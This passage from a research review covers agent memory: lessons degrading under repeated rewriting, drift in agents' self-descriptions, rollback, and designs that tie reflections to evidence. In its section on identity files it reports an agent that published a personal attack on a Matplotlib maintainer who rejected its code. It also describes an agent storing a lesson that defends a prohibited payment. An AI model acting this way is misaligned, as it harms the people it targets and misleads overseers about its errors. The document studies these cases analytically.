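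ExpeL's voting system can hide this kind of loss. In one run, the top rule began as specific advice about tasks such as examining an object under a lamp. After 200 rounds of edits, it read "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", followed by more general advice. It had 99 votes, but many of them dated from earlier versions with different content.

The coding agent's lesson could lose its conditions over two rewrites. The first omits the library, leaving "Date conversions can be off by a day." In the second, the model writes "I should distrust my date conversions", and the agent starts to doubt correct results from a library that works.

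Rewritten lessons can overfit when an agent sees too narrow a range of tasks. When all the puzzles came from one family, the agent still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In a related case, GPT-5 mini rewrote its memory 50 times while seeing only one task, recoloring the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size". The last referred to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute" and no longer recorded that the attribute was size.

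Overfitting usually makes a rule too specific, but in this example the lesson became vaguer. A lesson from an ALFWorld memory is a clearer example of overfitting. It was meant for tasks that involve heating an object and putting it somewhere, but it described putting a mug in a cabinet. Other tasks of that type use different objects and destinations.

If every session of the coding agent used the same faulty library, its lesson might become "Add one day to every converted date." This would work until someone repaired the library, and then the agent would make every correct date a day late.

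### Which part of an update does the damage?

An update can lose information in several ways. The model may leave something out when it first distills a record, earlier lessons may bias how it reads new records, and rewriting may wear down lessons that were fine. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update:

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
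|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Without any memory, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6%, so even the default was still slightly better than nothing in this test.

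Zhang and colleagues' numbers don't clearly support their claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. Forbidding it recovered about 7 of the 33 points between the default and the solved puzzles. Hiding the old lessons as well recovered another 20, but that benefit depended on how often the model updated its memory. When it processed eight puzzles at a time, hiding the old lessons gave no consistent advantage. Hiding them is also impractical, because a model that can't see its old lessons keeps writing duplicates. With batches of eight, the store had almost five times as many entries and eventually outgrew the context window.

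The model did better when it could delete lessons without rewording them than when it could only add lessons, whether it processed one puzzle or eight at a time. Larger batches also helped, and the default method reached 59.0% with 32 puzzles at a time. Still, every version that relied on lessons scored well below 76.6%, which means the model lost some information when it first turned a solution into a lesson.

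An automatic prompt optimizer recovered some of the loss by changing the puzzle solver's instructions, raising accuracy with a badly degraded memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt it selected instructed the model to treat any stored strategy as "a tentative hint" and to ignore it when it conflicted with the examples. The improvement therefore came partly from using the memory less.

### Keeping the episodes

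The result with solved puzzles suggests a simple test for any system that distills lessons: does the agent do better with them than with the records they came from? Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on ALFWorld four times, with these average success rates:

| Memory | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 51% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57% | 48% |
| AWM workflows | 69% | 46% |
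| ACE playbook | 75% | 60% |
| Records of past attempts | 91% | 82% |

Each record was a model's summary of one attempt, so the comparison shows the advantage of keeping attempts apart more than the advantage of keeping every word. The pattern was weaker on AppWorld, where Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 74% of tasks with ACE and at most 70% with records.

On the puzzle stream, agents in Auto mode filled their buffers with solved puzzles and wrote few lessons. Such an agent kept nearly all of its advantage over having no memory when the researchers let it read only the solved puzzles, but lost all of it when it could read only its lessons.

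According to the abstract, agents that could choose whether to consolidate were twice as accurate as those forced to. In the repeated runs, the agents that could choose (Auto) beat the forced agents (Force) by 49.0% to 43.2% when they updated memory after every puzzle, but lost by 39.8% to 47.8% with batches of eight. The stored puzzles seem to improve accuracy more dependably than the freedom to choose.

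Prompt length alone did little harm. When the researchers padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with unsolved puzzles, accuracy fell by less than four points. But the raw history of an agent that works for years will eventually exceed any context window, and the agent can't easily combine parts of that history to handle something new. Zhang and colleagues concede that keeping episodes "cannot be the long-term answer". In their survey of agent memory, *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that unrestricted growth can lower performance because errors in old records spread to new ones. An agent therefore has to distill or delete some of its records at some point.

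### Why other systems report gains

Several teams have found that distilled lessons help a great deal. Their results are compatible with the decline, partly because the teams usually compare an agent with lessons to an agent with no memory. All four models in OpenCode also beat that baseline at their peaks. A study that stopped at step 64 would have shown Claude Sonnet 5 improving by 18 points.

The kind of task matters too. Suzgun and colleagues tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 10% to 99% after it stored a short Python program that tries every combination. This one lesson solves every puzzle of this type, and running the program shows whether it works. Rewriting the lesson therefore can't mix up dissimilar episodes, and there are few conditions it could drop. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet only rose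 from 12% to 14%, because it kept doing the arithmetic without a program. On a 2024 mathematics competition, it rose from 23% to 50%, or from about 7 correct answers to 15.

ACE makes smaller changes to its memory. One component extracts lessons from an attempt, another turns them into short separate items, and ordinary code merges the items into the playbook, so a single update is unlikely to erase the whole memory. Each item has counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score of an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.4.

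ACE also depends on good feedback. In AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code ran, but a test of labeling financial documents gives no such signal. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues withheld the correct labels in that test and updated the playbook as the agent worked, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Storing lessons as separate items doesn't guarantee stability either. In the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, ACE's score on AppWorld ended 50 points below its peak with GPT-5.4 mini and 10 points below it with Claude Sonnet 5.

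The most direct challenge to keeping raw episodes comes from Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*. Their system distills strategies from both successes and failures, adds them to a store without rewriting the old ones, and retrieves only those relevant to the current task. On WebArena, a test of using websites, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash had these success rates:

| Memory | Success rate |
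|---|---|
| None | 40.5% |
| Past attempts (a method called Synapse) | 42.1% |
| AWM workflows | 44.1% |
| ReasoningBank strategies | 48.8% |

Here the distilled strategies worked better than the records of past attempts. One likely reason is that web browsing records, as Ouyang and colleagues argue, are long and full of irrelevant detail, whereas the ALFWorld records were summaries. ReasoningBank also never rewrites a strategy, so it avoids the damage that rewriting can cause. The drawback is that its store keeps growing, and *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which compares several memory designs, describes its token overhead as substantial. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did not test ReasoningBank, so it is unknown whether its advantage would last through hundreds of updates.

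*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) notes that AWM learns only from successful attempts. AWM could store a workflow for the coding agent's refactoring, but it would store nothing about the date library until a conversion succeeded.

Rewriting may be less harmful if the program tests each new version. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memory as Continuously Evolving Connectivity*, describe FluxMem, which stores each task separately, groups similar ones and distills a skill from each group. It then reruns the original tasks with the skill in the prompt and calculates a score:

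score = (η / log ℓ) × (1 − δ)

Here η is the success rate on the original tasks, ℓ is the length of the skill in tokens, and δ measures how much the skill has changed since the last version. The model repeatedly rewrites skills with low scores until the scores stop improving noticeably. An agent running on Kimi K2 went from 52.1% to 64.8% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. FluxMem also changes how the agent retrieves memories, so this gain doesn't show the effect of testing alone. Rerunning the original tasks can reveal that a lesson no longer works on them, but it wouldn't expose the flaw in "Add one day to every converted date" if all those tasks used the faulty library.

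### Would self-descriptions suffer the same damage?

The lessons in these experiments were about puzzles, shopping, household chores and other tasks, and none of the experiments tracked statements about the agent itself. The researchers also measured whether the agent succeeded rather than whether the lessons were true. Extending the results to self-descriptions is therefore an inference.

Zhang's web summary of the paper *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* gives a plausible explanation for how rewriting could remove specific facts from a lesson. Each rewrite is newly generated text that the model later uses as a record, and specific facts are the most likely to drop out because they are the hardest to predict from the rest of the text. After many rewrites, the memory resembles the model's prediction of a good lesson. In the coding agent's case, "the library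 returns the previous day" is the surprising part, while "double-check dates" could apply to almost any agent. Kozobarich's observation that agents in the AI Village kept their conclusions and lost their doubts fits this account, but the experiments didn't measure whether the least predictable details disappeared first.

Self-descriptions might also fare differently from lessons about puzzles. An identity file that the agent revises once a month goes through 12 rewrites a year, compared with 400 in the puzzle tests. But a false statement such as "I am careful" could stay in the file for years without failing a test, while a bad lesson about puzzles lowers a score that someone can check. Researchers could measure this by starting with logs of actions whose causes they know, as in the six-entry example. A model would write statements about the agent from all the entries at once, and separately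 by updating the statements as entries arrive. The researchers could then count how many statements were still true after 10, 100 and 400 updates.

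## How self-descriptions drift and whether the change can be undone

The term identity drift covers changes in an agent's self-description and changes in its behavior, either of which can happen without the other. Suppose the coding agent's identity file contains the sentence "I convert dates myself". If the agent replaces it with "I ask for help with dates" but keeps converting them alone, only the text has drifted. If it instead leaves the sentence in place but starts handing date tasks back to the user, only its behavior has drifted. Comparing two versions of the file reveals a change in the text, but detecting a change in behavior requires a record of how the agent handled similar tasks before.

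### Agents that edit their own moral boundaries

Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, measured drift in the text of agents' self-descriptions. They put 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert with too little water for everyone. An agent that runs out of water dies. The researchers gave each agent a profile with values, moral boundaries, a personality and goals. The characters include a medic who won't refuse aid to the dying and a raider who takes water at spearpoint. The program keeps the original of each profile unchanged, alongside a current version that the agent can edit.

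An agent can edit its profile only when it reflects. As in Smallville, it reflects once the total of its new memories' importance ratings reaches a threshold. The program then shows the agent both profiles and its most important memories, and the agent decides whether to revise the current profile.

In nine pilot runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. Ng and colleagues sorted these by theme, and self-deception was the most common, with 27 boundaries (24%). Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Hale, a water trader, died before reflecting in six of the nine runs. In another run, he revised his profile five times without completing a trade, and his self-description came to include "capable of self-deception".

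### Why this isn't evidence of self-knowledge

Ng and colleagues do not treat these sentences as self-knowledge, although they sound like insight. In the reflection prompt, the agent sees an old and a new self side by side and is asked whether "who you are now should change". This invites a story about personal change, even though the agent is also told that most reflections change nothing. The researchers also chose the theme of self-deception after reading the boundaries, and no independent raters checked their sorting.

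The researchers also don't attribute this way of writing to the model's training, though training for honesty and harmlessness could well make Claude write this way whatever happens in the desert. To find out, they would need to run agents without assigned characters, which they haven't done yet. They would also need to test other models to learn which habits are specific to Claude.

The rating scale may have contributed too. It gives an ordinary move a 3 and a genuine moral choice a 7, and it reserves a 10 for betraying or upholding a central value. Moral conflicts therefore trigger reflection sooner and dominate the memories the agent reads when it reflects. Some of the new boundaries also continue themes from the original profiles. Seraveth started with the value "Trust no one fully, least of all myself", which is close to her later rule against fooling herself.

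The simulation logged what the agents did, but Ng and colleagues haven't yet linked the revisions to those actions. Nobody knows whether Seraveth wasted less time after writing her rule.

### Fewer reflections, fewer revisions

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the threshold, with one run of 40 turns at each setting:

| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average turn of first revision | Agents alive at the end |
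|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 | 10 |

The threshold itself explains most of this pattern. An agent can record only one memory per turn, so reaching 150 points within 40 turns requires an average of at least 3.75 points per turn. Most agents at that setting probably never had the chance to revise their identity files. A higher threshold makes the file more stable by giving the agent fewer chances to revise it, so the stability doesn't show that the agent is less inclined to change it.

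Only eight of the 75 agents in this experiment revised their profiles, too few to show whether the threshold affects what they write. The ruthless characters gained two boundaries protecting other people at thresholds of 40 and 80, and none at 150. Early deaths further limit the evidence by leaving fewer agents to revise their profiles. In the three pilot runs for which Ng and colleagues report survival in full, 3 of 75 agents lived to the end.

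Counting boundaries would be a crude measure even with more revisions. The program treats two lines as versions of one boundary if they share at least 80% of their distinct words and their characters appear in a similar order. Dross, a drifter, began with "I will not kill someone who is no threat to me". When he changed "kill" to "kill or harm", the two lines shared 11 of 13 distinct words, or 85%, so the program reasonably recorded one modified boundary. But if he had deleted the word "not", reversing the rule, the lines would have shared 10 of 11 words, or 91%, and the program would still have matched them.

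### An identity file with no history

MicroVerse keeps the original profile, but outside the laboratory it can be impossible to tell whether an agent changed its self-description at all. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library, after he rejected its code. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the maintainer's account, which includes the agent's `SOUL.md`, a file with lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down."

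The agent's anonymous operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and a line about championing free speech had been added to the file. The spelling mistakes suggest a human author, but other lines read like a model's writing, and OpenClaw's template includes an invitation for the agent to edit the file. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it could have picked up attitudes from others, much as Isabella took up literature in Smallville. The maintainer thinks the operator most likely wrote some of the combative lines and the agent added others. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, but he can't determine who wrote the file.

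*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites this case as documented personality drift, and its researchers did not let any of their agents edit their own `SOUL.md`. That precaution makes sense in an experiment that compares personalities. However, the case doesn't establish that the agent rewrote its character, because there is no earlier version of the file to compare.

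A dated history of who made each edit would have resolved most of these questions. Without one, evidence of who changed what, and when, can disappear quickly. According to Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026), three agents on the chat platform Discord wrote to their `MEMORY.md` files 71 times in 22 days, or about once per agent per day.

### Restoring the description but keeping the memories

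In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's earlier self-description undoes the change. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and its original self-description told it to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then received five messages from users and decided what to store in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description and left the memories in place.

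GPT-4.1 judged the agent's answers to five ambiguous work problems, such as whether to approve a contract with one vague clause. It scored each answer from 1 to 7. "Decisive style" in this table is how strongly the answers showed the traits in the edited description:

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
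| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited description and memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam divides the change that remained after the restoration by the full change:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift toward decisiveness remained after the description was corrected. Tallam concludes that visible identity recovered faster than behavior, and calls this a ratchet. The longer an edited description stays in place, the more memories the agent stores under its influence, and the less a later correction can undo.

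However, the agent could have produced these numbers without a changed identity. All five messages asked for the kind of answer that the judge scored as decisive. Three stressed speed, and one of these asked the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness". Another asked for the most likely answer instead of a list of possibilities, and the last told the agent to compress any uncertainty. An agent that reads these messages and answers briefly may just be doing what its users want. The restored description included an instruction not to miss important uncertainty for the sake of speed, which the agent partly disobeyed. But its prompt also contained the conflicting messages, and a model can follow those without having become a different sort of agent.

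The experiment has no control agent that keeps the original description throughout, receives the same five messages and stores its own memories of them. If that agent also scored about 5.4, the temporary edit would have made no difference. If it scored closer to 2, the edit must have affected what the edited agent stored or how it worded its notes. The edit could have had a lasting effect only through those notes, because the model's weights never changed.

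The ratio is also fragile, since a one-point change in the judge's score on one of the five tasks moves it by 0.04. The edited agent had reached the top of the scale, so the judge couldn't record a stronger effect, and the true ratio could be lower. The ratio also depends on which trait the judge scores. By the same calculation, 94% of the loss in thoroughness survived.

### A high ratio from unrelated memories

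Tallam followed this with a larger pilot on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks. A program, rather than a judge, measured how far each answer was from the original agent's answer to the same task, using edit distance (how many characters differ) and a comparison of embeddings. The memories were now 50 short questions and answers about software tools, with no preferences about how to behave.

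On the embedding measure, the distance after restoration averaged 78% of the full distance for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Haiku. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from the ordinary effect of adding text to the prompt. But the design rules out the edit as a cause of any of the remaining distance. The 50 items were fixed in advance and identical under both descriptions, so the restored agent's prompt contained nothing from the period of the edit.

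The memories probably caused some of the difference that remained after the restoration. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters originally and 575 after the restoration, most likely because the memories added 50 brief answers to the prompt. Haiku's answers were further from the original with the restored description and these memories (0.145) than with the edited description alone (0.130).

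Random variation may explain some of the rest. The original agent's distance is zero only because the program compares each of its answers with itself. A model usually words its answer differently when it gets the same prompt twice, and the pilot doesn't measure how large that difference is.

Tallam plans a study of 2,700 answers with two further conditions. In one, the program restores the description and also deletes the memories. As Tallam points out, this must undo the change, because the model then receives exactly the prompt it started with. In the other, the program adds meaningless text of the same length as the memories, which will help to show whether their content matters.

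Drift can be undone if an agent's weights haven't changed, because restoring all of its earlier text restores its earlier tendencies. But this also deletes everything useful the agent has learned since.

### What an undo has to restore

Tallam argues that memory is harder to govern than a self-description, and expresses this in a formula for each layer of an agent:

g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

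Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behavior, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe one. For the self-description, Tallam's values give 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.02. For memory, they give 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or about 0.61.

These inputs are illustrative guesses, and Tallam's first experiment gives a reason to doubt the formula's assumption that memory affects behavior more strongly than the self-description does (0.80 against 0.50). Editing the description alone raised decisiveness by 5 points, while the original description with memories scored only 3.4 points above the starting level. The guess that memory is harder to reverse is more plausible, because a bad sentence in an identity file is in one place, while its effects on later notes may be scattered through hundreds of entries.

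If the coding agent stores "I mishandle dates", for example, it might later write "The user does the date conversions" and "Invoices take longer than other files". Deleting the first sentence leaves the other two, neither of which mentions the agent's ability. Undoing the change fully would require finding and removing those as well, or restoring the whole memory to an earlier version.

*ChronoMem* (2026) takes the second approach, saving versions of the entire memory and restoring one on request. The paper compares this with instructing a model to answer as if it had gone back to an earlier version, which leaves the later memories available to the model. Telling a model to disregard "I mishandle dates" has the same weakness, and it also repeats the sentence to the model.

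Restoring a self-description also requires that its old content still exist. In *CrystalMem* (2026), researchers cut the storage of several memory systems to a quarter and then restored it in full. Four of the systems regained only 71% to 89% of their earlier performance, while CrystalMem regained 98%. The test measured task performance, not identity, but the same limit applies to a self-description whose earlier versions the program has overwritten.

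Some consequences lie outside the agent. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding and colleagues distinguish reversing a stored fact, a half-finished task and an effect on the world, such as a payment. They found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed, and that reversing effects on the world was rarer still. Restoring an older `SOUL.md` for MJ Rathbun would not have taken down its blog post. To repair the damage from a false memory, an operator also needs a record of which actions depended on that memory, and most of these systems don't keep one.

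### Checking for drift with fixed questions

An operator can undo a change only after noticing it. Menon proposes a detector that works like a regular medical checkup:

1. Put a fixed set of questions to the agent and reduce its answers to a short code, called a hash.
2. Ask the same questions later and compute a new hash.
3. Count the positions at which the two hashes differ.
4. Report drift if the count exceeds a chosen threshold.

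Menon hasn't built or tested the file of identity markers meant to support such checks. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing one character changes about half of the bits, so the hashes of "I prefer Python" and "I prefer Python." would differ as much as those of two unrelated answers. The detector needs a hash that gives similar outputs for answers with similar meanings. It should also run each question several times, because a model's answers vary even when nothing in its memory has changed.

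Even with a better hash, the operator couldn't tell whether a change was good or bad. An agent that has learned to check the date library would answer differently from before, and the detector would report that improvement as drift. The operator also couldn't tell whether the difference came from the identity file, the memories or a new version of the model.

The more serious gap is that the detector checks only an agent's answers, which may not match its actions. Contreras found that models' reports about their own habits have little to do with how people rate their behavior. The coding agent might answer "I convert dates carefully" in every checkup while handing each date task back to the user. Giving it a date to convert would be more informative than asking whether it is careful, but would only test how it handles dates. Behavior that the checkup doesn't test can drift without affecting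 the result.

### Probing copies of real coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models fixed questions on a large scale, with controls that Menon's proposal lacks. They collected 57 long sessions in which people worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At various points in a session, they copied the conversation so far, asked a model a question with the copy in its context, and then discarded the copy. The question never entered the original session, so it couldn't influence later answers.

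Many of the 25 questions concern preferences or experiences, such as the model's favorite programming language. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh conversation, but choose Python and explain why after hours of coding. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the style of a standard assistant. Ding, Yu and colleagues then subtracted the score after a real session from the score after meaningless filler of the same length, so that the effect of having a long prompt would not count as drift.

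On one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83. Among newer models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was between the two.

The measured effect depends heavily on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.165 when scored by the main judge, but scores from five judges from different model families differed even on the gap's direction. Those scores did agree on which models drifted more. It is also debatable whether choosing Python is a fault. The measure treats "I don't have preferences" as the correct answer because it matches the assistant's usual style. The models' answers to direct questions about their identity hardly changed.

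Reading a lot of technical work apparently makes some models more direct. This shift was already present a tenth of the way into a session and then declined slightly. Transcripts from unrelated sessions produced about as much of it, so it didn't depend on the agent's own history. Both findings are evidence against the idea that an agent gradually loses its character.

Studies of conversation have found slower change. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models kept to their assigned characters less well as dialogues grew longer, especially when the dialogue had a practical goal. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews possible explanations, including that the opening instructions carry less weight as they become a smaller share of the conversation. A self-description at the start of the prompt could lose influence in the same way, even if its wording stays the same.

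Replacing earlier messages with a summary didn't solve the problem in the coding sessions. Across 169 such replacements, the gap changed by only 0.03 points on average. But inserting a reminder of about 78 tokens just before the question brought nearly every model's score close to the maximum.

But the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences and no experience of continuity between sessions, which nearly states the expected answers. Repeating the ordinary instructions worked equally well. The reminder also included an example of a correctly formatted command, and on other formatting tasks the reminder helped no more than an exchange that didn't mention the assistant's identity. It changes how the model answers next, but there is no sign that it reverses a deeper change.

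The reminder may be good enough for an operator, and unlike wiping the history, it keeps the real session in place. When a model continued the same task, that session made its tool calls more accurate because it contained the relevant file paths and error messages.

### Companions that run for months

People keep AI companions for months, while a coding session lasts hours or days. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) found that companion programs often store conclusions about the user and the relationship, including interpretations the user never confirmed. Some also give the agent a memory of itself that can be revised. In one program, Ombre Brain, memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. A companion with such a memory could come to describe itself mainly through its most dramatic conversations, because the ordinary ones would fade first.

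Shen, Li and colleagues simulated 12,960 days of conversation between six models and young users, and found that short tests systematically underestimated the risks. But they measured harm to the users, which doesn't show whether the models' self-descriptions drifted, because an AI companion can become more harmful over time without describing itself differently.

*Layered Observation of Persona Drift in Long-Running LLM Companions* (2026) is the closest thing to a long record of one companion. It is a field report covering about 78 days of use by one person. It separates effects of the companion's specification from drift in its persona, a distinction that short experiments rarely need. With only one user and one companion, it is hard to know what caused a change. The user's way of talking may have changed during those 11 weeks, and the companion may have been responding to that. Running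 a second copy of the companion with the same starting files and a scripted user whose manner never changed would help show whether the user caused the change.

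## Design choices that keep self-models tied to evidence

Restoring an old memory repairs damage that has already happened. Designers can act earlier by making false self-statements harder to store and easier to withdraw. They face six decisions, and the evidence for the safer options varies a great deal:

| Decision | Safer option | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to reflect | After several events, including successes | The model can compare failures with successes | Fairly good for task lessons |
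| What to show the model | Detailed records, with failures that a program extracted | Fewer reflections about the wrong task | A few small tests |
| Who writes the reflection | A model that didn't do the task, with reviewers | Fewer lessons that defend a mistake | One human-checked test that changed several things at once |
| Whether to replace the records | Keep them and link each reflection to its sources | Higher task success, fewer new failures | Good, from tests on several benchmarks |
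| How to load it | Load claims about ability only for relevant tasks | A false claim affects fewer tasks | Mostly argument |
| Who may revise or delete it | A program logs every edit and can reverse it | Someone can trace and undo errors | Design proposals and small artificial tests |

Nearly all of this evidence concerns lessons about tasks, so applying it to statements like "I am careful" is an inference.

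### When to reflect and what to show the model

A model that reflects after every failure has no successes to compare the failure with. MetaReflection produced much more effective instructions when it drew them from four tasks at a time. Reflecting less often also keeps an identity file more stable, but in MicroVerse this was mostly because the agents had fewer chances to edit it.

The prompt can limit how much the model has to guess. Dixit and colleagues had a program pick out the failed actions. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, the reflection prompt includes the evaluation server's official result, so the robot's model doesn't have to judge its own success. The model must also give the attempt and call numbers behind each lesson. The prompt also includes a warning that coordinates measured in one scene "are not commands for another scene". A coding agent could use a similar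 warning, because a lesson from a failure with one date library may not apply to all work with dates.

### Who writes the reflection

When an agent writes a lesson from its own mistake, it may defend the mistake. Zhu, Qi and colleagues call this the self-confirmation trap in *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026). In their example, a customer-service agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and retry.

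In their system, two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons, and the first two vote on each one. A single vote against a lesson blocks it. Human annotators then checked the stored lessons from a set of retail tasks:

| Method | Attempts compared | Lessons that endorsed an error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reflects on its own attempt | 1 | 22% |
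| ReasoningBank | 1 | 16% |
| ReasoningBank, several attempts by one model | 4 | 11% |
| Zhu and colleagues' system | 4, by two models | 5% |

Comparing more attempts cut ReasoningBank's rate by 5 points. The mix of models, the separate writer and the vote together account for the remaining 6 points, so the test doesn't show how much the separate writer helps.

The measure also misses the mistake in the invented coding log, because it counts lessons that endorse something the agent did wrong, and "I mishandle dates" instead attributes the library's error to the agent. An outside writer could still help correct this mistake if it had logs of two different models getting the same wrong date from the same library.

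### Reflection grounding

Du uses the term "reflection grounding" for requiring an agent to cite specific episodes for each reflection. For example, an agent that writes "API X is unreliable" would need to cite three actual failures. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes a system that enforces a similar rule by discarding any output that lacks the required fields or refers to unsupported evidence. The system also gives empty or tautological reflections a score of zero.

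Citations are more useful if the agent follows them. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* with a system called WikiTrace, which links each lesson to the full record of the attempt it came from and to a summary of why that attempt succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons in its prompt, along with instructions to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

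In Lee and colleagues' tests on eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 points without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked records. Among tasks it usually solved without memory, the agent failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the linked records. It also failed 9.7% of these tasks when rerun without memory, so some failures are ordinary variation.

Linking a rule to the attempt it came from can make errors in the rule easier to detect. In one example, ExpeL wrote a rule that a household task was finished once an object was beside a lit lamp. The attempt behind the rule contradicted it, but the agent using the rule couldn't see that attempt and failed a task it could solve without memory.

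Part of WikiTrace's advantage may come from its instructions, because the agent with lessons alone had neither the records nor the prompt to check them. On the text-based tasks, WikiTrace outperformed lessons alone by 0.6 to 12.4 points even in runs where it opened no records. It also reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those runs, so the prompt may have made it more selective. Giving an agent the same warnings without the records would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the records. Opening a record was most useful after something had gone wrong. WikiTrace led by 10.4 points in those cases and by 3.7 when nothing had gone wrong.

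### Why a real citation can support a false conclusion

A checker can confirm that entries 1, 2 and 3 exist and that all three tests failed. The word "mishandle" also implies that the agent caused the failures, which the entries don't show.

Liu and Zhao (2026) study this kind of addition in *Memory Is a Derivation*. Their example is the memory "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The conversation history may confirm the move and the job without showing that the job caused the move. They compared 400 memories that two programs had written from conversations with the passages each memory cited and with other passages from earlier in the conversation. With these other passages, they found support for nearly 60% of the memories whose citations were insufficient. Between 17% and 21% of all the memories remained unsupported.

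A grounding rule may reject a true memory because the writer cited too little, or accept a false one because every citation is real. The three models tested as automatic checkers mostly made the second mistake, accepting 59% to 89% of the unsupported memories. Models also supplied the reference labels, so these rates depend partly on other models' judgment.

Checking each detail of a statement separately creates more chances to reject a true statement. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true details, and these errors are independent, a true statement with five details passes only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Liu and Zhao found an effect of this kind when they asked checkers to verify additional true details.

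Even a perfect checker can't find a cause that nobody recorded. If the log contains only "wrong date", the checker can establish only that the cause is unknown.

### Confidence, contradictions and expiry dates

When the support for a statement is uncertain, the agent should record that uncertainty alongside it. Words like "probably" are unreliable for this. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) describes work by Kwon which found that consolidation can remove them and turn a tentative report into a statement of fact. A separate confidence field is less likely to be lost in a rewrite, provided that the model can't change it without new evidence.

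A contradiction check compares a new statement with those already in memory. It can detect that "I mishandle dates" conflicts with a record of forty correct conversions, but it can't determine which to believe. Du suggests preferring newer records to older ones, and a user's statement to an agent's inference. These rules won't always be right, since a user can also mistake a library fault for the agent's error.

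The order of checks also matters, because a duplicate filter that runs first can reject a contradictory statement before the contradiction is detected. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test in which such a filter rejected 206 of 400 writes before they reached the contradiction detector. Most were exact copies, but "X is A" and "X is B" can also look like duplicates because nearly all their words match. When both statements passed the filter, the detector replaced the older one after about six seconds.

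An agent that avoids a task never learns that it can do it. Expiry dates on beliefs address this problem. Du proposes lowering a belief's confidence when no new evidence confirms it, retiring it after a set period, and occasionally testing it against counterexamples. The period should run from the last confirmation. If it restarted whenever the agent read the belief, a false belief that loads every day would never expire.

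These safeguards can also be too strict. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) distinguishes excessive stability, where valid updates fail, from excessive plasticity, where the agent stores distractors as if they were updates.

### Withdrawing a belief when its evidence fails

When new evidence undermines a belief, the program also has to find whatever depends on that belief. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system addressed this by recording the reasons for each conclusion, so that a program could withdraw the conclusion if a reason failed.

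Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to agent memory. PACMI keeps the text of every memory and gives it one of four states:

- Active: the agent can use it now.
- Needs verification: it rests on something that has changed.
- Historical only: it belongs to an earlier situation.
- Superseded: newer evidence has replaced it.

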